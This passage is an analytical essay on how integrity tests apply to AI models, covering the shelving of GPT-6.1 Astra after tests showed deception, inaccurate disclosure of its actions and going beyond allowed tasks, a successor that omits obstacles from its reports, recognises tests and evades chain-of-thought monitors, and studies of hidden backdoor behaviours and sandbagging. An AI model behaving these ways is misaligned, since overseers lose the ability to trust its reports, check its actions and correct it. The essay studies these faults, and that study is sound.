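The main defence of integrity tests is that an employer with more applicants than jobs has to turn people away anyway. This doesn't apply to an AI developer, who has no fixed number of models to refuse. The developer has to justify each rejection by weighing that model's risk against leaving customers with the existing one.

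### What followed the rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In the company's own tests, it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do without checking first.

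OpenAI had a stronger basis for rejection than a low score on an integrity test, because it had seen the model do the things it objected to, although only in tests. The case is closer to that of an applicant who takes money during a trial shift. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how the model would have behaved with the public, for the same reason that an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have behaved.

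*OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* (Asianet Newsable) reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement. Customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new model than they would have with an October launch. The day after the release, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety requirements slow the pace of releases.

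It is less clear how much of the problem the replacement fixed. OpenAI reported from its own tests, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the previous Astra release, on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

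thezvi argues that similar scores are therefore a bad sign, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone cannot settle this. They are what OpenAI would see if GPT-6.2 were about as safe as GPT-6, but also if it were less safe and better at recognising tests.

### Retraining against the test

Retraining can remove the sign that a test detects without removing the disposition. Sheshadri and colleagues did this deliberately with models in which they had planted behaviours. They collected prompts that made the models confess, rewrote the confessions as answers that revealed nothing, and trained the models on those answers. The models confessed far less often but still showed the planted behaviours. A developer who trains a model to stop admitting to something on a test could produce the same result by accident.

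The sandbagging experiment also suggests that retraining can work. Training each sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the affected task restored its full performance. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a short-term precaution because it removed sandbagging more reliably than their tests detected it. Training on other tasks did not remove the fault, so a model retrained on the tested tasks may still misbehave on the rest.

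Suppose a model fails the 80 percent accurate test and has a 17 percent chance of being dangerous. The developer retrains it. If the model is dangerous, there is a 60 percent chance that retraining removes the disposition and a 40 percent chance that it only teaches the model to pass. The chance that the retrained model is dangerous is therefore 7 percent. Passing the original test doesn't reduce that figure, because the model would now pass whether or not it was dangerous. Passing a new test of the same accuracy that wasn't used in the retraining would reduce it to about 2 percent.

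Repeated attempts also make a dangerous model more likely to pass by luck, even if the retraining has no effect. The chance of passing this test is 20 percent on a single attempt, but the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 67 percent if the errors are independent. A developer who reports only the final pass makes the result look much stronger than it is, so outsiders need to know how many versions failed first.
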